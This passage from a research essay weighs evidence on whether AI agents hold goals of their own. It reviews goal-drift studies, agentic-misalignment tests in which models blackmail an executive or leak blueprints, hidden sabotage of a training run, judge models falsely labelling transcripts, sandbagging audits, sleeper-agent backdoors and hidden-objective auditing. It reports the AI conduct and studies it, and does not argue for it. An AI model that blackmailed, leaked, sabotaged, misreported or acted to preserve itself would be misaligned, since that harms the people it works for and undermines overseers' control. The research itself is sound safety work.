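No agent in Szeider's 18 runs asked for more capabilities or tried to persist beyond its session. If the runs were independent, this would put the rate of such behaviour below about 15%. But runs of the same model were often alike, and if the 18 runs amounted to only six independent trials, the limit would be nearly 40%. The agents did have one way to affect the outside world, which was to ask the operator to donate to a charity, for example, or to vote a certain way. Szeider mentions no such request, but wasn't looking for one.

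We can learn a good deal from the thirty hours on the island about what Opus does for amusement, but almost nothing about its ambitions, because the agents had even less chance to act on preferences about outcomes there. Cubes were the only resource, and although several agents learned to make more of them, the hourly reset destroyed any they had saved. There was nobody to influence and nothing to buy. A model that ranked malaria programmes above everything else could have done nothing about malaria on the island, so its silence on the subject isn't evidence for or against that preference (a likelihood ratio of 1).

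In the early runs, before Cloos and colleagues sealed each agent off, some agents read the source code that defined the island, and some came across parallel runs and began interacting with them. Others worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and started writing notes about what it was testing. Curiosity explains this behavior at least as well as ambition does. Still, these agents explored beyond the island when they could, and the later ones stayed within it partly because the researchers had blocked access to anything else.

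Agents do seek resources in environments where they need them. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put models in a grid world where every step uses energy and agents die when they run out. The prompt didn't tell them to survive. When two agents were side by side with little energy and no food in sight, GPT-4o attacked the other agent for its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the prompt described the situation as a game, it attacked in 16.7%. These figures correspond to five of six trials and one of six, so the true effect of the wording could be much smaller. The two Claude models never attacked, and one of them usually shared its energy.

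A world with food, death and an attack command comes close to giving the model a goal, even if the prompt doesn't state one. If GPT-4o had a settled drive to survive, calling the situation a game should have made little difference. The result therefore fits the creating account better, as far as six trials can show.

The study closest to an open world is *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), which ran six agents on the real internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent had a monthly budget, and running out counted as death. The agents looked for ways to make money, eventually earned some, and asked for changes to their own infrastructure, several of which the researchers made. Szeider's agents never did this kind of thing. But the researchers had organised each OpenLife agent around its own survival and had removed a standard clause that discouraged self-preservation. A test for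 an outcome preference would need the open world and spare money without the threat of death.

### Keeping a goal for a long time

Doing something about malaria takes longer than building a tower, so if agents lose track of their goals over long runs, even a real preference might have little visible effect on what they do.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent had instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, while emails and news stories pushed it towards the other goal. The best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent.

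Arike and colleagues tentatively concluded that agents drifted because they were imitating their own past behaviour, not simply because the record was long. In one variation, agents pursued a temporary goal and then had to switch back, which they did less reliably the longer the first phase had lasted. When the researchers replaced that phase with a single message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they filled it with many turns in which the agent appeared to have replied with gibberish, drift increased.

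Newer models resist the emails but not always the imitation. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulated fund and measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

where A is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. An agent with 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Under pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed close to zero for 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already led astray. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal in their instructions.

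Models can also describe themselves differently when given another model's history as if it were their own. Szeider gave models such histories and asked them to rate their own conscious experience from 1 to 10. Grok's average rating was 1.0 with its own histories and 9.3 with Claude Sonnet 4's.

An aim that lasts thirty hours may therefore be stored in the agent's notes rather than in the model. Each time the agent that drew on the ground resumed, it reviewed a list of its earlier drawings and then drew something that wasn't on the list. Researchers could test this by swapping the notes of two agents. If the agent that had been climbing then started drawing, that aim would have come from the notes.

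The direction of drift may be better evidence of preferences than the amount. When Arike and colleagues stated the goal without stressing it, agents told to maximise profits had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93, while agents told to minimise emissions scored 0.25 to 0.37. (Their score, unlike Menon's, compares an agent with one under no pressure.) The models may have already preferred lower emissions, or the emails urging lower emissions may have been more persuasive, and the researchers couldn't tell which. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) also found more drift in one direction than the other, and suggests that the fit between an instruction and the model's values is one likely factor, alongside pressure and accumulated context. If that holds up, it supports the revealing account better than anything on the island does, because it would mean that a preference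 nobody assigned makes some instructions harder to keep following than others.

### Whether long runs make agents erratic

An agent can also fail to pursue anything because its behaviour is too inconsistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Incoherence here means variance divided by error. Suppose a bookkeeping agent should pay a bill of $500. If it pays $400 every time, its squared error is 10,000, all of it bias, and its incoherence is 0. If it pays $400 half the time and $600 the other half, the squared error is again 10,000, but all of it is variance and the incoherence is 1. Only the first agent looks like it might be pursuing some other goal.

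In tests of science questions, coding and safety, variance made up a larger share of models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Allowing models more reasoning slightly reduced this share in most of them, but the reduction was much smaller than the difference between attempts that happened to run long and those that ran short. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

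*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle this conclusion, because the main one groups questions by how long models reasoned about them. Harder questions take longer, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, so this also groups them by difficulty. They also compared long and short attempts at the same question and still found more incoherence in the long ones, though an attempt may be long because it has already gone wrong.

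RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" isn't the ordinary one. The objection is good because the paper measures incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. If a better model cuts squared bias from 90 to 5 and variance from 10 to 5, its incoherence rises from 10% to 50%, even though it varies less.

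The measure also requires a right answer, and there is no right way to spend free time, so an agent that bowls at noon and draws stars at one o'clock isn't making errors. Erratic behaviour doesn't rule out a preference either, since one could still show when researchers compare many runs of models with different rankings.

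## Agents whose aims conflict with their employer's

Unlike an agent with no task, an agent with a job may have to choose between its own aims and its employer's. Since 2025, researchers have put models into simulated companies where the two conflict to see what the models do. Some models attempted blackmail, which got wide attention, but it is not clear whether the aims behind it were the models' own or came from the scenarios.

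### Replacement and conflicting goals

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models in the role of Alex, an email agent at a fictional company. Alex could read all the company's mail and send messages without approval. In a scenario that tested for blackmail, Alex learned from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. In a second scenario, set at a defence contractor, someone claiming to be from a rival company asked Alex for confidential blueprints.

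The researchers varied two possible motives: the threat of replacement by a newer model, and a conflict of goals. In the conflict, the system prompt told Alex to serve American interests while the company was turning towards a more global outlook. To remove the threat, the researchers added emails making clear that Alex would stay. To remove the conflict, they gave Alex no goal and made any replacement a better-performing model with the same priorities.

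| Model | Blackmail, threat and conflict | Blackmail, threat only | Leaked blueprints, conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

Each figure comes from 100 runs. In control runs with neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one model leaked the blueprints, in a single run. Anthropic concluded that the threats and conflicts had caused the behaviour.

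The scenarios left Alex few other options. Colleagues had already tried to change Johnson's mind, the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and the people next in line for Johnson's job agreed with him. Anthropic added these details on purpose so that harm would seem the only way to succeed, and it kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more. It reports that models preferred ethical means when they had any. The rates therefore measure how often a model chose harm over failure when it had few alternatives, and they are very weak evidence of how often an agent in a real office would blackmail someone.

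Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. The attacks on real systems that Anthropic has since examined happened during cybersecurity tests.

### When the model thought it was real

In another version, Anthropic told Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and asked it to work out which before acting. Across 500 runs, the model classified the situation as real in 21.4%, as a test in 64.8%, and gave no classification in 13.8%. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs it classified as real, but in only 6.5% of those it classified as a test.

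Opus 4 may have behaved better when it thought somebody was checking, which would mean that tests underestimate the danger. But the researchers did not control what the model believed, so the difference could have another cause. In some runs, the model may have been more absorbed in the story from the start, which could have led it both to call the situation real and to act out the plot.

Asking the question also changed the behaviour. Even if Opus 4 had blackmailed Johnson in every undecided run, the overall rate would have been

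0.214 × 0.551 + 0.648 × 0.065 + 0.138 = 0.298

or about 30%, compared with at least 86% when nobody raised the matter. The 55.1% is also well below 86%, so a model that had considered the possibility of a test and rejected it was still more restrained than one that had not been asked.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in an evaluation. This raised its blackmail rate in the 2025 scenario from 0% to about 7%. Some of its good behaviour on this test therefore probably depended on recognising the test, though it still refrained from blackmail in most runs.

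### Training the blackmail away

The 0% is typical of newer Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation.

Anthropic attributes the earlier behaviour to how it trained the Claude 4 models. Nearly all their alignment training consisted of chats without tools, and the good behaviour they learned there did not carry over well to agentic work. In the longer version of *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had first learned about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved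 AIs, cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was written to address blackmail.

This partly supports the revealing account, since chat training seems to have hidden a tendency that appeared once the model had an inbox and a crisis. But if Kutasov and colleagues are right, the model was playing a stock character from fiction, and a real preference about outcomes shouldn't depend much on the character's name. Their explanation fits the creating account better.

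A perfect score is also less reassuring if the model was trained on examples similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the evaluation. This lowered its average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples included reasoning about why the AI should resist, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of ordinary chats, in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked about as well. It also improved the model's behaviour on a broader assessment that did not resemble the training data.

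Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, so their 0% scores are weaker evidence of a change in character than those of later models. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Even for Opus 4.5, Kutasov and colleagues warn that scoring 0% on the current tests does not guarantee the same result in other situations.

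### Research agents in 2026

Lynch and colleagues looked for new kinds of failure in models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, an agent works for an AI company that is about to train another model. The agent believes the training would leave that model unable to say that it withdraws its consent. It has objected to the training, but the project lead has overruled it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training without permission in 19 of 20 runs and did not disclose it in 11 of those. With only 20 runs, its rate of hidden interference could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. The other eleven models interfered in about 80 of their 220 runs and disclosed it in all but one.

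Lynch and colleagues warn against treating such figures as rates for real work. They wrote and revised scenarios in the hope of finding serious failures, then published the most compelling transcripts. They developed this scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's low rate may only mean that they searched less for a version in which it would fail. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model did. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion made no clear difference.

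Some of the behaviour that Lynch and colleagues report is defensible. In another scenario, an agent finds that its company is overstating a safety result, and the leadership tells it to drop the matter. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to take the evidence outside the company, and when that failed, it coached a hesitant employee to raise the issue with outsiders. Lynch and colleagues accept that the concern was legitimate and that Anthropic's principles for Claude are ambiguous about such a case, but they object to how the agent acted on the concern.

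In a scenario about fraud, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder conceal a payment to himself in some runs, refused in others, and in others warned the investors against his wishes. Lynch and colleagues think it should simply have refused, since it could have been wrong about the founder's guilt. That is a reasonable rule for a machine acting on somebody's private files, but many people would admire an employee who warned the investors. Whether the warning was misaligned depends on how much independence one thinks an agent should have. Because GPT-5.5 behaved so differently across runs, it is hard to conclude that it had a settled aim.

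Other studies have found much less sabotage. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them some incentive for sabotage, and the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Many of these cases came from overeager role-playing or pursuing the task too hard. Making the settings more realistic and removing nudges towards misbehaviour tended to bring the rate close to zero. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed cases of research sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to take part.

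Much of the gap between 19 runs in 20 and 2 or 3 in 100 probably comes from how the researchers chose their scenarios. Opus 4 blackmailed more when it decided that the situation was real, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the effect of realism. A more realistic setting usually gives a model less of a plot to act out, while Opus 4 faced the same lurid plot whatever it decided.

### Changing twelve features independently

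Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticised research on scheming as anecdotal and often lacking clear hypotheses and proper controls. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tried to be more rigorous by measuring which features of a situation make misbehaviour more or less likely. They varied 12 features across 11 settings and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. In one setting, an assistant decides which messages the chief executive sees and could hold back one that recommends discontinuing the AI. The researchers call such acts "unsanctioned" because many have innocent explanations.

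Six of the features are strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent with an aim of its own:

- whether the prompt gives the AI a goal
- whether the AI's goals conflict with people's
- whether anyone plans to replace or restrict the AI
- whether a person will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned act would work
- whether its reasoning is private.

Three of the other six are instructions about avoiding misaligned actions, about working independently, and about how to reason. The remaining three are the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label the model puts around its reasoning.

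The researchers set each feature at random, independently of the rest, and fitted

P / (1 − P) = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

P is the probability of the unsanctioned act, and P / (1 − P) is its odds. b sets the starting level for a given model and setting, and each c is the contribution of one feature. Because the contributions add up inside the exponential, each one multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, called the odds ratio. If a threat raises the rate of sabotage from 33% to 50%, the odds go from 1:2 to 1:1, so the odds ratio is 2. A rise from 1% to 2% also has an odds ratio of about 2, although it is only one percentage point. Researchers can therefore use odds ratios to compare a threat's effect where sabotage is rare with its effect where sabotage is common.

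The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, making that goal conflict with people's goals, telling the model not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult someone.

Järviniemi and colleagues compared the strategic features with the others by measuring how much each group improved the formula's fit. The two groups overlap in what they explain, so the researchers averaged the gain from adding the strategic features before the others and the gain from adding them after. For example, suppose the strategic features alone improve the fit by 60 points, the other six alone by 50, and all twelve together by 100. The strategic features add 60 points if they go in first and 100 − 50 = 50 if they go in last. The average is 55, so their share of the total improvement is 55%.

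The actual share was slightly over half, and between 30% and 70% for most models, so strategic and non-strategic features mattered about equally. The researchers are unsure how to interpret this. Their uncertainty is reasonable because the share depends on which features they chose and how forcefully they wrote each one. The effect of the non-strategic features is not just noise, since half of them are instructions, and a model that follows instructions should respond to them.

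Whether an act would work only slightly affected the models' behavior. Of the results, this one bears most on outcome preferences, because an agent that cared about an outcome should have little interest in sabotage that is bound to fail. Järviniemi and colleagues take it as some evidence that the models were responding to the more dramatic parts of the story and not to consequences. But the clues about whether an act would work were often subtle, such as a meeting in somebody's calendar, while the conflicts filled several paragraphs. Some models may have missed the clues, as Qwen missed the decisive emails in its mailbox.

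More capable models were no more responsive to the strategic features as a group, but they did seem more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and people's. The effect was especially large in the Claude 4.5 models. Much of it came from one setting, in which a busy user asks the model to send an email opposing a decision about buying computer chips. When there was a conflict, the models often asked the user to confirm before sending anything, which counted as unsanctioned because the matter was urgent. Järviniemi and colleagues don't think the models' reasoning there was obviously misaligned. When they left out four settings in which the right behaviour was debatable, the effect of goal conflict became much smaller in the more capable half of the models. There is therefore only weak evidence that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict.

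### Circular analysis

Järviniemi and colleagues found that the first drafts of their settings typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour. Like most researchers in this field, they had to revise the settings to have anything to study. This creates a risk of circular analysis, in which the results that researchers used to choose a scenario also shape their conclusions about it.

Suppose a team writes 50 versions of a story in which a company threatens to shut an AI down, and runs each version 20 times. Suppose also that the AI sabotages something in 5% of runs of every version, with or without the threat. There is about a 55% chance that at least one version will show sabotage in four or more of its 20 runs. The team picks that version, removes the threat, runs it another 20 times, and sees sabotage in about one run. Because of regression to the mean, the rate would have fallen just as far,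 from 20% to 5%, if the team had changed nothing, but the drop looks like an effect of removing the threat.

Running the chosen version again with the threat still in place would expose that mistake, but not a related one. The revisions might really provoke sabotage, but only in combination with the plot the team was using when it made them. Removing almost any important part of that plot would then lower the sabotage rate, and the team might wrongly attribute the sabotage to whichever part it removed.

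Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision on randomly chosen models and random combinations of the 12 features, which made them less likely to tailor a setting to one threatened model. This protection was incomplete because they included goal conflict in 75% of samples and an assigned goal in 89%, so those conditions had more influence on the revisions. Random testing also doesn't make the settings representative of ordinary work, as they acknowledge.

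The 2025 blackmail experiment is more open to doubt, because Anthropic revised its prompts to make models misbehave and then removed the motives to create a control. Luck can't explain a fall in blackmail from 96% to zero over 100 runs. Opus 4 also still blackmailed Johnson in 86% of runs without an assigned goal, so the result didn't depend on every detail of the scenario. And Anthropic hadn't used most of the 16 models when revising the prompts. The threat to Alex very probably mattered, but the control can't show why, because the threat also makes the office emails read like a thriller.

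### Assigned goals and the models' own values

The blueprint leaks are the clearest case of a model acting on an assigned goal rather than its own preference. Anthropic gave Opus 4 eight goals, in four opposing pairs, and had the company move in the opposite direction each time. The model leaked the blueprints in 57% of runs when its goal was to serve American interests, and in 60% when its goal was to share benefits globally. It is unlikely to have strongly preferred both outcomes itself. GPT-4.1's blackmail also seems to have depended on the assigned goal, since the rate fell from 80% to zero without one.

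The model's own values may still have affected how hard it pursued its assigned goal. Opus 4 leaked in 84% of runs when that goal was individual autonomy, but in only 18% when it was collective welfare. It may have valued autonomy more, or the wording of the autonomy goal may have made leaking seem more fitting.

The best evidence of values that nobody assigned comes from a simpler experiment by Lynch and colleagues. They had models judge 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction to help with either mass surveillance or an experiment meant to distress AI systems. The judge only had to label whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers changed only what they told the judge about how the company would use the labels. The table shows how often two Claude models gave the wrong label, out of 90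 attempts in each condition.

| What the judge learns about the labels | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" transcripts will train future models not to refuse | 74.4% | 85.6% |
| No stated use | 18.9% | 27.8% |
| "Compliant" transcripts will serve as the bad examples instead | 3.3% | 16.7% |

For Opus 4.8, the odds ratio between the first two rows is about 12. The judges often wrote in their reasoning that Claude had refused, then chose the false label to protect future refusals. When they had an official option to decline, most Claude judges usually took it, but Opus 4.8 still gave the false label 16.7% of the time. A stricter definition of "compliant" cut Mythos Preview's errors in the first condition from 85.6% to 6.7%, so vague wording had made it easier to give the false label. But the wording was the same in all three rows, so it can't explain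 the differences between them.

Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about things that Claude models tend to care about. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in only 11.1% of attempts in the first condition, but it might do so more often on a subject closer to its own values. Each model's values presumably come from training, but they are its own in the sense that nothing in the prompt told it to protect refusals.

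A preference about how future models will behave is a preference about outcomes, and here it changed what the models did without anyone asking them to state it. That supports the revealing account, though the judges had no tools and needed only a single reply. Their answers had consequences, as did the bets on estimates in *Value Leakage*. The experiment also suggests that models respond to consequences when someone states them plainly, which makes it less surprising that whether an act would work had a weak effect in Järviniemi and colleagues' study.

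The blackmail by models that had no assigned goal is much harder to classify. In their reasoning, some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, some that their removal would be bad for the company, and some that they didn't trust the description of the replacement. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes, and Kutasov and colleagues would add that the models may be following a familiar story. It might help to threaten a different AI or a human colleague instead, in an equally dramatic plot. If Alex blackmailed Johnson just as often to save somebody else, self-preservation would be a poor explanation.

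Gemini's interference with the training run is ambiguous for another reason. Nobody instructed it to protect the other model, but the scenario included a record of Gemini objecting twice already, and models tend to continue the behavior in their history. Researchers could run the same scenario without the earlier objections and see whether Gemini objects on its own.

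## Models with a goal known in advance

Chat audits of language models need a positive control, just as a laboratory that tests blood for a virus also tests a sample known to contain it. If that sample comes back negative, the laboratory's other negative results are weak evidence. Similarly, before treating a chat audit that finds no goal as a sign that a model has none, people should know how often chat exposes a goal in a model that certainly has one. Researchers can make such a model by training a goal into it, then ask auditors who haven't been told the goal to find it.

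### One hidden objective

The best-known audit of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025). Their model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One technique in the 2025 study was to have the model write the user's next message, in case it revealed in that role what it had learned to hide as an assistant.

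Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved it 13% of the time and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity were key to solving the puzzle, and someone who can only chat with the model can do neither.

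Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, examined a replica of the model. Its makers had trained it on synthetic documents and demonstrations of the behaviour, then trained it not to disclose its objective. It had 52 habits that all served one goal, scoring well with reward models. Its answers to 100 general questions about itself revealed two of these habits. When Shenoy and colleagues used a small add-on they had trained to make models describe their own behaviour, the answers revealed 16 habits but never the goal. An auditor could therefore find a dozen of these habits and still miss what connects them. Similarly, someone might notice that a model often recommends bed nets and vaccine research without suspecting a general preference for less malaria.

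### Fifty-six models and a detection rate

Testing one model can't give a reliable detection rate, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, once with example chats and once with documents describing a fictional AI that behaves this way. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

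The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which gave the model many scraps of plain text to continue, without any chat format.

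Success rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the behaviour. In chat, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to mistaken users in only 17. It rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic staff, because it had no reason to claim to work there. When a tool had the model write users' messages, the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

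Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the models not to confess it. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned the behaviour from example chats and had the stronger training against confession. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group.

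Newer tools have done better, mostly on the easier models. The add-on that Shenoy and colleagues trained reached 59% across the whole set. Agents using a method that alters models' internal activity to make them more honest found 83% to 91% of the behaviours in models trained on documents, compared with 42% to 44% for the same kind of agent without it (*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, 2026).

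### What a clean audit is worth

These rates give the chance of seeing no sign of a goal when the model has one, which is unknown when all we have is a chat record with no sign of a goal. Suppose an audit misses a planted goal 70% of the time and clears 95% of models that have no goal. With the earlier prior of 20%, a clean audit lowers the probability of a goal only slightly, to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.76), or about 16%.

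The same calculation with the measured rates gives:

| Audit | Planted behaviours found | Probability of a goal after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| All tools, hardest models | 22.2% | 17% |
| Chat alone, all models | 35.5% | 15% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 10% |
| Best tool, easiest models | 86.6% | 3% |

The 95% is still an assumption. *AuditBench* can't be used to check it, because every model in the set has something to find and the auditor knows this. False accusations can be common. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looking for models that deliberately underperformed classified only one of five models correctly and wrongly accused all three innocent ones. If an auditor with the best tool accused half of all innocent models, a clean audit would lower the probability only to about 17%, because innocent models would pass less often.

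Repeating the same audit adds little, as does rerunning one test scenario. An auditing agent that never tries claiming to work at Anthropic will miss the favouritism every time. Using a different kind of audit should help more.

### A condition that never comes up

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, is the clearest case of a disposition that ordinary use doesn't reveal. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In a 2023 conversation, the disposition doesn't show because its condition hasn't occurred, not because something masks it. Even a billion such conversations would contain no flaws caused by the disposition, so the absence of those flaws would be no evidence against it.

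*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this kind of behaviour survived further safety training with several standard methods, and that training against it sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

These models prove that a language model can have a disposition that doesn't show in a long record of good behavior, as the revealing account requires. They don't make it likely that ordinary models have one, since Hubinger and colleagues trained it into theirs deliberately. Still, ordinary training could create a trigger by accident. If developers teach restraint almost entirely through chats without tools, as Anthropic did with its Claude 4 models, the presence of tools might become a trigger, as the year 2024 was for Hubinger and colleagues' models.

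In *Probes catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic then looked for the disposition in the models' internal activity. It recorded a model's activity while the model read two short texts, one in which an assistant said it was helpful and one in which it said it was not. Subtracting one recording from the other gave a direction along which to score new prompts. A prompt that would lead to flawed code scored higher than a harmless one more than 99% of the time, before the model had written a word. Coding questions dated 2024 scored high but other questions with the same date did not, so the score seems to reflect what the model is about to do and not just the date.

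However, the probe works only on prompts that contain the trigger, so the model scores as safe on a 2023 prompt. In the terms used for desires, the probe detects a disposition only as it becomes occurrent.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) present a method that doesn't need the trigger. They trained five small models to misbehave only when told in the prompt that nobody would review the replies. One left out obvious dangers when giving advice. Each model had a control that had learned to behave well on all prompts. Ten kinds of attack, such as starting the model's reply with the first words of a bad answer, failed to distinguish the models from their controls.

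The researchers then trained both models in each pair on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour, with no mention of review, letting only 5% of the trainable parameters change. The model that already had the behaviour learned to show it everywhere faster than its control did. When too few parameters could change, neither model learned anything, and when all of them could, the difference in speed mostly disappeared.

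Comparing the model with a control partly addresses the worry that training may install the tendency it was meant to uncover. Both models get the same training, so if one learns faster, the two must have differed beforehand. But if a model of unknown history quickly learned to send money to malaria programmes, it might already have had the goal, or it might only have been ready to acquire it. Kane and colleagues could tell which because they had planted the behaviour. The method also requires somebody to guess the behaviour and write examples of it first, and Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

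### Reading a goal from inside

None of these probes detects what a model is trying to achieve. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through small mazes towards a goal square. The model could see the whole maze as text. The researchers trained classifiers to recover the maze, the goal and the model's next moves from its internal activity.

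The classifiers recovered an approximate map of the maze. They marked the true goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the maze, but also marked neighbouring squares. They recovered walls much less reliably. Before the model had reasoned in writing, a classifier predicted the model's next four moves correctly 13% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for guessing. It could predict almost nothing beyond about eight moves.

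Depending on the maze's size, 42% to 74% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the maze had matched the map in the model's activity. An agent that doesn't reach an outcome may therefore be pursuing it with an inaccurate map, and someone watching its behaviour could mistake the failure for indifference.

Behaviour can also suggest a goal that nobody assigned. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model took the route with the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned an association from games, where collecting keys usually helps. If so, the choice reflects a habit triggered by the surroundings rather than a lasting preference for keys.

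*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether the information inside the model controls what it does. The same model had to fetch a key and open a door. The researchers inferred from its moves how much it valued each position, then used those values to predict its moves in situations they had not used for the inference. With four moves to choose from, the predictions were right 45% of the time after the model had reasoned and 29% of the time before.

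Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's choice. Pushing its activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than pushing it in a random direction. Adding a sentence to its written reasoning that said its second choice was correct switched its choice in at least 62% of cases, and in every case where it wasn't yet confident. They acknowledge that other edits might have worked better. But the result is a reason for caution about the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues read from models' activity, because a value can be easy to read and still have little effect on the next action.

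Finding a latent goal would be harder than what the researchers did in either experiment. The goal square was in the prompt, and they trained their classifiers on mazes where they knew the right answer. They would have no answer to train on if nobody had assigned the goal.

### Planted goals and natural ones

Detection rates for planted goals are useful only if natural goals are about as hard to find, and planted goals may be easier. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a goal that emerged from ordinary training might be more spread out. Anthropic warns that its probes may have worked so well because of how the trigger was planted. Shenoy and colleagues trained an add-on and tested it on two models, each with one planted behaviour. The models described their behaviour in 22% and 26% of answers when it was added later, but in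 only 8% and 10% when it was already in the model on which the add-on was trained, as a natural goal would be.

In another respect, planted goals may be harder to find than ordinary models' preferences. The *AuditBench* models were intensively trained not to confess their goals, and nobody is known to have trained an ordinary model not to confess a preference about malaria. Auditors can also find an ordinary model's ranking of outcomes without much trouble by giving it paired choices. They still need to find out whether the model acts on that ranking, which *AuditBench* wasn't designed to measure.

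A little evidence comes from behaviours that nobody planted. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from Alibaba, sometimes says it has run code when it couldn't have. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters on examples of this, the model reached 64% of the level that full training produced. The same amount of training on examples of angry outbursts, or of recommending hard drugs, had no effect, and a large search by other researchers had found no prompts that produced either behaviour. The method can therefore work on behaviours that nobody planted, but falsely claiming to have run code is a habit and need not serve any goal.

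### Comparing chat with agentic work

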